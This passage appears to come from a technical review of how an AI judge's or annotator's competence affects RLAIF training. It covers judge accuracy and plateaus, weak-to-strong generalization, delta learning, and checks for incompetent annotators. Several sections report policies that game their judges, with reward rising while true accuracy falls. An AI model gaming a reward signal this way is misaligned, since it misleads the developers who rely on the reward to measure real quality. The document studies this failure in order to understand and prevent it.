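| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 33% to 30% | 60% to 88% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 33% to 21% | 59% to 94% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% | 0.65 |
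| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 33% to 11% | 60% to 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 33% to 2% | 62% to 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 61% to 47% | not recorded | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 61% to 44% | 65% to 93% | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% | 0.97 |

The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. No pairing's average accuracy ever rose more than four points above its starting level. In the worst case, the judge ended up accepting every answer from a policy that was right 2% of the time.

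In all 12 pairings, the judge had a positive J before training, between about 0.24 and 0.64 at Wang's threshold. In theory, every policy should have learned something if the judges' errors had been random. Late in training, the judge Qwen 2.5 1.5B accepted at least 98% of wrong answers, so its J was at most 0.02 even if it accepted every correct one. The comparison with the theory is loose because the rewards were graded rather than binary, but a positive J before training clearly didn't protect these policies.

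Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe doesn't work. To check, Wang trained both policies with the same recipe but rewarded them for matching the correct answer. The larger policy improved by 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved before. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could have been chance. The recipe may explain why the smaller policy didn't improve under the judges, but not why it got so much worse under some of them, since its accuracy at step 150 was 32% when it trained on correct answers.

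Rising accuracy on the training answers was weak evidence that these policies were learning. It rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. Training answers are sampled at random, whereas on the held-out problems Wang had the policy choose the most probable token each time. In the four cases that Wang checked, the samples had mostly become more concentrated on answers the policy already favoured. After 50 steps against Qwen 2.5 3B, the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points with random sampling, but by only 3.5 points when it chose the most probable token each time, a change too small to detect statistically. The same thing happened after 50 steps with correct-answer rewards, so it results from the training recipe and is not a sign of judge hacking.

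Better judges generally had lower plateaus. The Spearman rank correlation between plateau and AUROC across pairings was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, though the difference was barely detectable for OLMo 2. Across families, size was a poor guide to the plateau. With the 0.5B policy, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.85 for OLMo 2 7B.

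### Does the judge's skill matter, or its gap to the policy?

Judge hacking may depend on how capable the judge is compared with the policy, in which case a mediocre judge might be safe for a weak policy but dangerous for a strong one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Alternatively, the judge's own skill may determine how fast and how far any policy can exploit it.

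Kenton and colleagues mainly tested debate, in which a second player criticises each answer before the judge decides, but they also ran a comparison without it. In that run, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded for correct answers, and then declined while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less and less correlated with correctness. The policy exploited the judge even faster when the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better.

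When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, hacking sped up. This fits the gap view and the other view equally well, because weakening a judge both lowers its skill and widens its gap to the policy. Separating the two views requires comparing judge-policy pairs in which the more skilled judge also has the larger gap to its policy.

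Wang chose two such comparisons in advance. The gap was the judge's AUROC minus the policy's accuracy, with both converted to log-odds. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 3B judged the 0.5B policy, with a gap of 2.40, and Qwen 2.5 7B judged the 1.5B policy, with a gap of 1.49. If the gap determined how long a policy takes to exploit its judge, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long as the 1.5B policy. Instead, the false positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% after about 26 steps with the 3B judge, compared with 90 with the 7B judge. In the other comparison, the pairing with the larger gap also reached the halfway point sooner, after about 19 steps compared with 37.

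Twelve pairings are too few to settle whether AUROC or the gap correlates more strongly with the plateau and the time it took to exploit the judge. AUROC had the stronger correlation with both, but the intervals for the differences include zero. Only the correlation between plateau and AUROC was clearly different from zero. The two measures are also closely related, because with only two policies the gap is the judge's AUROC in log-odds minus one of two constants. Several pairings share a judge or a policy, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent experiments would, and the reported intervals are probably too narrow.

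More importantly, nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as their policies, while Kenton and colleagues were writing about judges weaker than the policy. The one exception was Qwen3 0.6B, which judged the 1.5B policy. The policy exploited it about as fast as it exploited Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which doesn't support the gap view. But this judge solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy solved 61%, so the judge was only slightly weaker at the task. It also came from a different model family, and both plateaus were so close to 1 that neither could be much higher than the other. The results don't rule out a gap effect when a policy is much more capable than its judge.

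In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a judge that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 steps, the researchers asked three much stronger models whether the policy's answers met the criteria for which it had just started to earn credit. On medical questions, all three rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end, weighted by the importance of the criteria. On science questions, the figure rose from 63% to 75%.

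The medical figures come from a policy with 7 billion parameters. With policies of 14 and 32 billion, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. If the gap between policy and judge were decisive, the larger policies should have exploited the same judge more. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the judge made a large difference. The stronger models then rejected between 15% and 21% of the new medical credits, with no upward trend. This suggests that the judge's own skill matters more than the gap, at least over this range of policies.

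The two views may also be less opposed than they seem, because a judge's skill depends on whose answers it judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Its J on Qwen3's answers could therefore be at most 0.17. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models' wrong answers contain more surface errors, such as contradictions, while a stronger model's mistake tends to run consistently through the whole solution.

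This compares different models rather than tracking one policy as it improves, and none of these models had trained against the judge. But it suggests that a gap between policy and judge could matter even if the judge's skill is what counts, because a policy's remaining mistakes get harder to see as it improves, and the judge's J falls. Wang's data show a small version of this effect. All four judges paired with both policies had a lower AUROC on the larger policy's answers, so an AUROC measured on a policy's own answers already reflects some of the gap's effect.

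Replacing the judge with a somewhat better one may not help much at that point. Zhou and colleagues compared how well GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B filter out wrong answers. When the answers came from strong models, or the problems were very hard, the two gave similarly small improvements. Both models are old, and a current judge would do better on the same problems, but developers also use current judges on stronger policies and harder questions.

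### Judges trained on a stronger model's labels

Developers often can't afford to run their best model as a live judge, so they have it label data and train a smaller judge on the labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested how well this works. The strong model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general chat prompts from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these examples to train Qwen3 judges with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reproduce the strong model's reasoning first. The researchers then trained three small models against these judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the resulting policies, so its scores served as the gold standard throughout.

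Before training any policies, Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test examples. Training the judges on the labels improved agreement considerably and left only a small difference between judges that reasoned and those that didn't. A developer choosing by this test might well have picked a judge that didn't reason, because it was cheaper.

When a policy was trained against a judge that scored immediately, its reward rose while its score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Gupta and Joshi note that this happened with such judges of every size, and the reward hacking was severe even with a 14B judge. But a policy trained against a 4B judge that reasoned before scoring did very well when gpt-oss-120b scored it.

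The test probably predicted so little partly because its answers came from a pool of other models. It measured how well the judges scored ordinary answers, before any policy had searched for answers that they overrated. A similar limit applies to Wang's correlation between AUROC and plateau, which comes from judges used without extra training. Teaching a judge to score better on a test can also make it easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a small judge fine-tuned to check mathematics. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward diverged sharply from the one GPT-4o would have given. This did not happen with a judge that had no such fine-tuning, or with a simple rule-based checker.

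The policies trained against reasoning judges, however, achieved their high scores partly by learning to write answers that gpt-oss-120b also overrated. The same answers did well with other judges on a popular benchmark. A fairly weak policy, trained for long enough against a small judge, can therefore find errors that the small judge shares with the much stronger model it learned from. The high scores don't show that these policies had become more useful.

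Liu, Yu and colleagues gave the non-reasoning judges a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b, but this didn't solve the problem. Reasoning judges worked much less well when trained on the strong model's scores alone than when they also learned from its reasoning. Judges that reasoned at greater length produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored higher. The researchers left out the KL penalty because it hadn't improved results in their trials. The setup is close to the usual pipeline of annotator, reward model and policy, except that the annotator was far more capable than the policies. A competent annotator was not enough to prevent reward hacking when the model trained on its labels was easy to exploit.

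### Is there a safe level of accuracy?

Gupta and Joshi report what looks like a threshold in judge accuracy. Training against a judge with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, and training against one with 92% or more improved it. The figures come from *VerifyBench*, in which Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 2,000 answers to reasoning questions and then used four of the judges to train Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics. Half of the answers in VerifyBench are correct, so the accuracy of a judge that always gives a verdict equals (1 + J)/2. The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate J.

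| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Approximate J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |

Four judges and one policy are too few to locate a threshold, which could lie anywhere between 81% and 92% and would probably move with a different policy or a longer run. Training against a judge with a J of about 0.62 made the policy worse, although random errors at that rate should only have slowed its improvement. Yan and colleagues attribute this to bias in the rewards from weaker judges. Qwen3 1.7B may also have been less accurate on the training problems than on the benchmark.

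The medical study falls in the same range. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel of stronger models on 82.9% of the medical criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1%. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. So the weaker judge was useful for a while, and a developer who stopped at the right moment would have kept most of the benefit. But it would have been hard to know when to stop, because the reward from GPT-4o-mini was still rising.

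Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when the policy was trained against the better judge, strong models that were not shown the rubric preferred the answers from before training overall. The policy had learned to cover more of the points on the rubric, but its answers had become less factually accurate and less concise. This is a fault in the rubric, and a more competent judge would only have applied it more faithfully.

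A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a specialised judge that was far more accurate than a rule-based mathematics checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also cite a checklist-based judge that scored below specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most used mathematics, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

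All four judges in the VerifyBench training experiment could see the correct answer, but judges in RLAIF usually have no reference answer. When a separate test removed the reference answers, Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, and Qwen3 1.7B's from 81.1% to 62.1%. None of the 12 models that Yan and colleagues tested this way, including one with 235 billion parameters, scored above 80.2%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones would presumably do better. But a developer who picks a small, cheap judge because it scored over 90% with reference answers should expect it to be much less accurate without them.

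## How far annotator skill caps the trained model

An annotator that is right 70% of the time produces labels that are 70% correct. The labels, the reward model and the policy have separate limits, so a reward model trained on these labels is not necessarily capped at 70% accuracy, and the policy is not necessarily capped at the annotator's own skill at the task.

An annotator's skill limits the accuracy of its labels almost by definition, since only outside help, such as a reference answer, can make them more accurate. It sets no fixed limit on the reward model, which can be far more accurate than the labels if their errors are random, and less accurate if the errors are concentrated on some prompts.

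The policy's skill differs in kind from skill at comparing answers, because the policy writes them. It may have learned lease accounting from textbooks before preference training, so that mediocre labels are enough to bring this knowledge out. It may instead exploit a flaw in a reward model that ranks ordinary answers very well.

### The argument for a strict cap

Training adjusts a reward model to reduce its disagreement with the annotator's labels. Taken to its limit, this produces a model that matches every label, including the wrong ones, and is right exactly as often as the annotator. On this argument, more data or a larger reward model only brings the result closer to that limit.

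A similar cap appears when a model learns to imitate a weaker model's answers. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes training models such as GPT-4o mini on the outputs of weaker ones such as Llama 7B. The weaker model's accuracy limited the stronger model's, and the stronger model learned to make the same mistakes.

But a reward model is never a perfect copy of its annotator, and an imperfect copy can be better than the original. Call the model that learns from the labels the student. Let a be the annotator's accuracy, c the share of its correct verdicts that the student reproduces, and w the share of its wrong verdicts that the student reproduces. With only two answers to choose from, a student that departs from a wrong verdict must pick the right answer, so

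student's accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

A student that copies its annotator perfectly has c and w equal to 1, so its accuracy is a, the same as the annotator's. A student is more accurate than its annotator whenever it reverses more wrong verdicts than correct ones. For example, suppose the annotator is right 70% of the time, and the student reproduces 95% of its correct verdicts (c = 0.95) but only 60% of its wrong ones (w = 0.6). The student's accuracy is then 66.5% + 12% = 78.5%, although it still agrees with the annotator on 84.5% of pairs.

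The trained model may drop wrong verdicts more easily than correct ones because wrong verdicts are harder to predict. Errors with no pattern the model can learn tend to average out.

The student may also have learned the subject in pretraining. A large reward model's pretraining data includes a lot of text about accounting, and "prefer the answer with correct accounting" is a simpler rule than "prefer correct accounting, except on leases". The student then doesn't have to learn any accounting from the labels, only that the developers want correct accounting. This stops working if the dataset contains many lease questions on which the annotator makes the same mistake, because learning the exception then helps the student predict the labels.

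A policy can also get past the cap by learning from comparisons between two wrong answers, because preferring the better one can still move the policy toward the correct answer. Suppose one answer to the lease question charges $3,000 to the year, and another charges $10,500 because it overlooks that the lease began in April. Imitating either answer would train the policy to make a mistake, but a label that prefers $10,500 rewards spreading the rent over the lease, which the correct answer also does.

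### Training a strong student on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far a student can get past its annotator. They worked at OpenAI with a series of models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. They first trained a small model on gold labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on gold labels for comparison. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

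PGR = (student's accuracy − annotator's accuracy) / (accuracy with gold labels − annotator's accuracy)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student does no better than its annotator, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with gold labels. On 22 language classification tasks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak annotators. The largest students often recovered more than half.

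Students did much worse at reward modelling. On the preference data OpenAI used for ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the annotator was only slightly smaller. For example, if the annotator was 65% accurate and a reward model trained on gold labels would be 80% accurate, a PGR of 10% means the student was 66.5% accurate. Students could therefore exceed their annotator's accuracy, but most of the loss from using a weak annotator remained. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and didn't train a policy.

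Part of the problem was that students learned the annotator's errors. When the student was much larger than its annotator, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised the PGR by about five percentage points, but finding that point requires gold labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data a student should learn to imitate its annotator perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. More labels from the same weak annotator can therefore make the reward model worse.

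Larger students copied fewer of the annotator's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This fits the idea that a student departs from labels that conflict with what it has already learned. Burns and colleagues also tested students on artificial errors and found that they did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

They then tried to encourage this independence by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest annotator and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, the best method was to fine-tune the student on the task's text, without any labels, before training it on the weak labels, but this still left most of the gap. Using a chain of models, each labelling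 data for a slightly larger one, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward models.

#### What has changed since 2023

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and six public preference datasets. The researchers trained a small annotator on half of each dataset's labels, had it relabel the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the new labels. The annotator had 1 billion parameters in the Llama family and 1.7 billion in the Qwen family. The table gives the reward model's gain over its annotator, in percentage points, when the researchers used no special method.

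| Dataset | Llama: gain | Llama: PGR | Qwen: gain | Qwen: PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 32% | −3.1 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.1 | 99% | 0.5 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 73% | −0.4 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.1 | 123% | 1.5 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.9 | 146% | 0.8 | about 1,000% |
| RAIL | 1.0 | 56% | −0.5 | −19% |

The Llama students all beat their annotators and recovered far more of the gap than OpenAI's students did. One possible reason is that the Llama students were chat models, or close to it, so earlier training had probably taught them much of what people prefer. OpenAI started from base models, which have only been pretrained. The datasets also differ, so this explanation is a guess.

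PGR can mislead when there is hardly any gap to recover, as the Qwen results on PKU-SafeRLHF show. The student gained less than one point over its annotator, but the PGR was about 1,000% because gold labels would have gained less than a tenth of a point. The 1.7B annotator was already about as accurate as an 8B model trained on gold labels, so on this data at least, a much smaller model wasn't a less competent annotator.

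Le and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether these reward models work on other data, such as a helpfulness dataset with different prompts and annotators. The ordinary students scored on average 1.0 points below a gold-trained model on their own dataset and 6.4 points below on other datasets. But 5.2 of those 6.4 points remained when the student had gold labels from its original dataset, so the weak annotator accounted for only about 1.2 points. The choice of data therefore mattered much more than the quality of the labels. A penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to the original model's reduced the annotator's share to 0.2 points.

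In both studies the annotator was trained on gold labels for the same task. An off-the-shelf model that was not trained on expert comparisons of lease calculations may do much worse at comparing them.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that models with 7 billion parameters improved more with annotators of their own size than with annotators of 1.5 billion, and that larger student models gained more from weak supervision than smaller ones did.

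### Changing only the annotator

A more direct test is to keep the task and the model being trained fixed, change the annotator, and measure how good the resulting policy is. Lee and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts. Their three PaLM 2 annotators, from largest to smallest, agreed with human labels 78.0%, 73.8% and 62.7% of the time. The researchers trained separate policies on labels from the largest annotator, the smallest annotator and humans, then measured how often people preferred each policy's summaries to those of the model it started from.

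| Source of labels | Labels' agreement with people | Reward model's accuracy | People preferred the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% |
| Largest PaLM 2 | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% |
| Smallest PaLM 2 | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |

When label accuracy fell by 15 points, the reward model's accuracy fell by eight and the policy's win rate by three. The difference in win rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for summary length. The reward model trained on the smallest annotator's labels seems to have been more accurate than the labels themselves, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

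The smallest annotator probably had the least harmful kind of incompetence, because many of its errors came from position bias. Averaging over both orders of the responses turns these errors into nearly even labels, which give the reward model very little information without training it toward wrong preferences.

The policies may also differ more than their win rates show. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the largest annotator and changed only its prompt, which raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%. The policies trained on the two sets of labels won 63% and 67% of comparisons against the starting model, a gap much like the one between the policies from the largest and smallest annotators. But when people compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after the adjustment for length. Lee and colleagues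 don't report a direct comparison between the policies trained with the largest and smallest annotators, which might have shown a similar preference.

In the prompt experiment, the worse labels produced the more accurate reward model, at 77.9% against 74.2%, but people liked the resulting policy less. With only two policies, this could be a fluke, but it is a reason not to use a reward model's accuracy to predict how good the policy will be.

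#### Very small annotators

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used a much smaller annotator, the 125-million-parameter OPT-125M from 2022. They trained it on part of HH-RLHF and had it label the rest. They then used DPO to train policies with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters on these labels, and trained other policies on the original human labels for the same pairs.

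The policies trained on OPT-125M's labels scored about as well as those trained on human labels, and sometimes better. When Tao and Li varied the annotator for the 1.3B policy, labels from trained annotators with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave nearly the same results, and OPT-125M's labels sometimes gave better results than GPT-4's.

OPT-125M was more competent at this task than its size suggests, so the result is weaker evidence against a cap than it looks. The model had been trained on many thousands of human labels for exactly this task, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. HH-RLHF's human labels are noisy, but a model trained on many of them can average out some of the mistakes. Tao and Li found that when OPT-125M's choice differed from the human label, its choice was the better answer in nearly half of cases. They also found that its choices were mostly uncertain when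 the two answers were close in quality, where errors do little harm.

A large reward model scored the policies' answers, and GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, but people didn't check the results. Each policy's win rate was near 50%. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in quality.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found the same pattern with newer models. The annotator was Qwen 2.5 0.5B, trained on 30% of the human labels from four Reddit forums on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. Another AI model compared answers from policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters against those of their starting models. The policies won 53.9% of the time on average when trained on human labels, 55.8% when trained on the annotator's labels, and 56.6% when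 training gave the annotator's more confident labels more weight. None of these policies improved much, and the human labels come from Reddit votes, which are a poor guide to whether an answer about engineering is correct.

So a small annotator can be good enough for ordinary chat if it has some human labels to learn from. None of these experiments tests an annotator on a subject in which it lacks competence.

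### When the annotator knows more than the training answers

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the annotator's skill seemed to matter a great deal. Many open models were first trained to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5 (supervised fine-tuning) and then trained on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised their win rates by more than ten points, which made AI feedback look very effective.

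Sharma and colleagues also dropped the labels and trained the models to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. This worked at least as well as the two-step method for every base model they tried. When they used GPT-4's answers in the first step, adding GPT-4's labels in the second brought little or no further benefit. The results were similar with Claude as both writer and annotator. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from using an annotator that was better than the model that wrote the training answers.

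This is evidence that the effect of an annotator's skill depends on what the policy has already learned. An annotator can improve a policy a lot if it has only seen worse answers than the annotator would write, but much less if it has already learned from the annotator's own answers. The experiment doesn't establish that the policy can never surpass the annotator.

GPT-4 also judged the finished models in the main experiments. This should have favoured the policies trained on its preferences, which makes the success of plain imitation more surprising. But GPT-4 may also have rated answers higher when they resembled its own, which would have favoured imitation.

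Two further results suggest that the labels weren't the main limit on the trained model. When Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preference pairs made from Llama 7B's answers, its win rate was 68.5%, close to the 71.1% it reached with pairs made from its own answers. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Switching the base model changed the win rate by more than 20 points, while switching the pairs changed it by less than three.

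They also built a simple simulation with 100 possible answers, ranked by true quality. A strong teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. The student writes 500,000 pairs, and the true quality scores determine the labels, so the annotator is as competent as possible. Training on these labels improves the student but leaves it well below a model that imitates the teacher, because the student rarely writes an excellent answer. An annotator can only choose between the answers it sees. If neither answer to the lease question accrues the rent, the policy can't learn to do so from a chartered accountant's label.

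### Labels from no annotator at all

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed the annotator from Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training chat models. In the recipe's preference stage, strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000, and a model with 8 billion parameters trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.

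Geng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answer the same prompts, and labelled the 3B model's answer as preferred every time, without anyone reading either answer. Training on these pairs raised the 8B model's average score across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. Most of these benchmarks use answer keys or programs for scoring, so this result depends much less on AI judges than Tao and Li's results do.

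They then had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs. It agreed with the automatic labels 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. Only the labels changed, so the comparison isolates their effect. Reversing about one label in five made almost no difference to the policy, although GPT-4o may have been wrong in many of the cases where the two disagreed.

#### How two weak answers can help

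The "delta" in the title is the difference in quality between the two answers. Geng and colleagues argue that a policy can learn from this difference even if the better answer is no better than what the policy could write itself. They first tested this with a trivial measure of quality, the number of bold headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer.

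| Training | Average number of bold headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training by imitation pulled the model down towards three headings, whereas training on comparisons taught it that more headings are better, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. An incompetent annotator could cause the same kind of exaggeration in a harmful direction. If it keeps preferring slightly tidier answers to slightly more accurate ones, the policy may end up far tidier and less accurate than anything in the data.

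Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each model is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its arrow and the ideal one. Let α be the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. Training on pairs from a stronger and a weaker teacher moves the student in the direction

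stronger teacher's arrow − weaker teacher's arrow

This difference points partly towards the ideal arrow whenever the stronger teacher really is more accurate, however poor both teachers are. The student improves if

(α_stronger − α_weaker) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap

The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers also points towards the student's existing errors. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the overlap is usually tiny in a space with many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs would improve the student.

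Language models learn from much the same text, so their errors probably don't point in random directions. This method subtracts one teacher's vector from the other's, so a misconception that both teachers share equally cancels out, which is an advantage over imitation. But if the stronger teacher and the student share a misconception that the weaker teacher lacks, training will reinforce it.

#### How weak was the supervision?

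The 3B model averaged 57.5 on the benchmarks, about the same as the student's 57.2, but the averages conceal large differences between subjects.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 3B | Student before | Student after | Student after Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
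| PopQA (recalling facts) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |

On competition mathematics, the model that wrote the preferred answers was twice as good as the student, so those pairs were hardly weak supervision. The instruction-following results are better evidence against a cap, because the student started ahead of the 3B model and still gained seven points. Factual recall barely improved with either dataset, as we would expect if preference training mostly draws out abilities the student already has. This suggests that better labels alone wouldn't have taught the student many new facts.

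Pairing Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the 0.5B version raised the average only to 59.3. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between the two models grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 14B or 32B model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making both answers less likely, which does more harm when both are much better than anything the student writes.

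Developers still need to know which model is better at the task. Size is a good guide on average, but if neither Qwen model can answer lease questions correctly, the larger one's answer may only be better written. Training on that label will then teach the policy to write well while still giving the wrong number.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the labels had to teach. Summaries, chat and instruction-following mostly require a model to do something it can already do, so a weak annotator's labels only have to be roughly right. A policy that has already learned IFRS 16, the lease accounting standard, might likewise tolerate some bad labels on lease questions. If it hasn't learned the standard, it can learn only what the labels and the answers contain.

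The successful weak annotators also made fairly harmless errors. PaLM 2's smallest model often chose an answer by its position, OPT-125M had low confidence on close pairs, and the automatic labels in delta learning didn't depend on the answers' content. None of these studies used an annotator known to choose wrongly more than half the time on a whole subject. The case for a cap is strongest with such an annotator, because its errors don't average out.

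The claims that a tiny model's labels can beat human ones rest on AI judges, which may share the tiny model's preferences. Lee and colleagues used human evaluators, and the policy trained on the smallest annotator's labels did slightly worse, though perhaps only by chance. AI judges are still somewhat useful for evaluating chat. But on questions about lease accounting, a judge that confuses cash with expense would give full marks to a policy that had learned the same confusion from its annotator, and the experiment would seem to show that the annotator's skill made no difference.

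A better test would have annotators of different skill label the same answers to the same accounting questions, train the same policy on each set of labels, and ask accountants to mark the results. None of these studies did this. Geng and colleagues' relabelling experiment probably came closest, but it covered general prompts and used benchmarks instead of experts.

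## How to detect that an annotator is not competent

A wrong label looks the same as a right one in the dataset, and an annotator that misunderstands leases can label hundreds of lease questions without contradicting itself. Developers can check an annotator's labels against correct ones, look for contradictions among its labels, or compare several annotators with each other. Checking against correct labels takes the most work because somebody has to determine them, but no other method reliably catches a mistake that every available model makes.

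### Test pairs with known answers

Survey researchers have long mixed questions with known answers into their surveys to check who is paying attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines which test questions suit preference data. The correct label should be nearly certain, and the pair should look like the ordinary pairs around it.

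One of their models of an annotator shows why certainty matters. The annotator judges a pair properly with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. If a proper judgment would favour answer A with probability p, then

P(annotator picks A) = ½ + θ × (p − ½)

Suppose a competent annotator picks A with probability p, and an incompetent one chooses at random. When p is 0.6, the competent annotator picks A 60% of the time and the incompetent one 50% of the time. When p is 1, the figures are 100% and 50%, so the gap is five times as wide. The number of pairs needed to detect a gap falls with the square of its width, so one pair with p = 1 is at least as useful for detecting incompetence as 25 pairs with p = 0.6.

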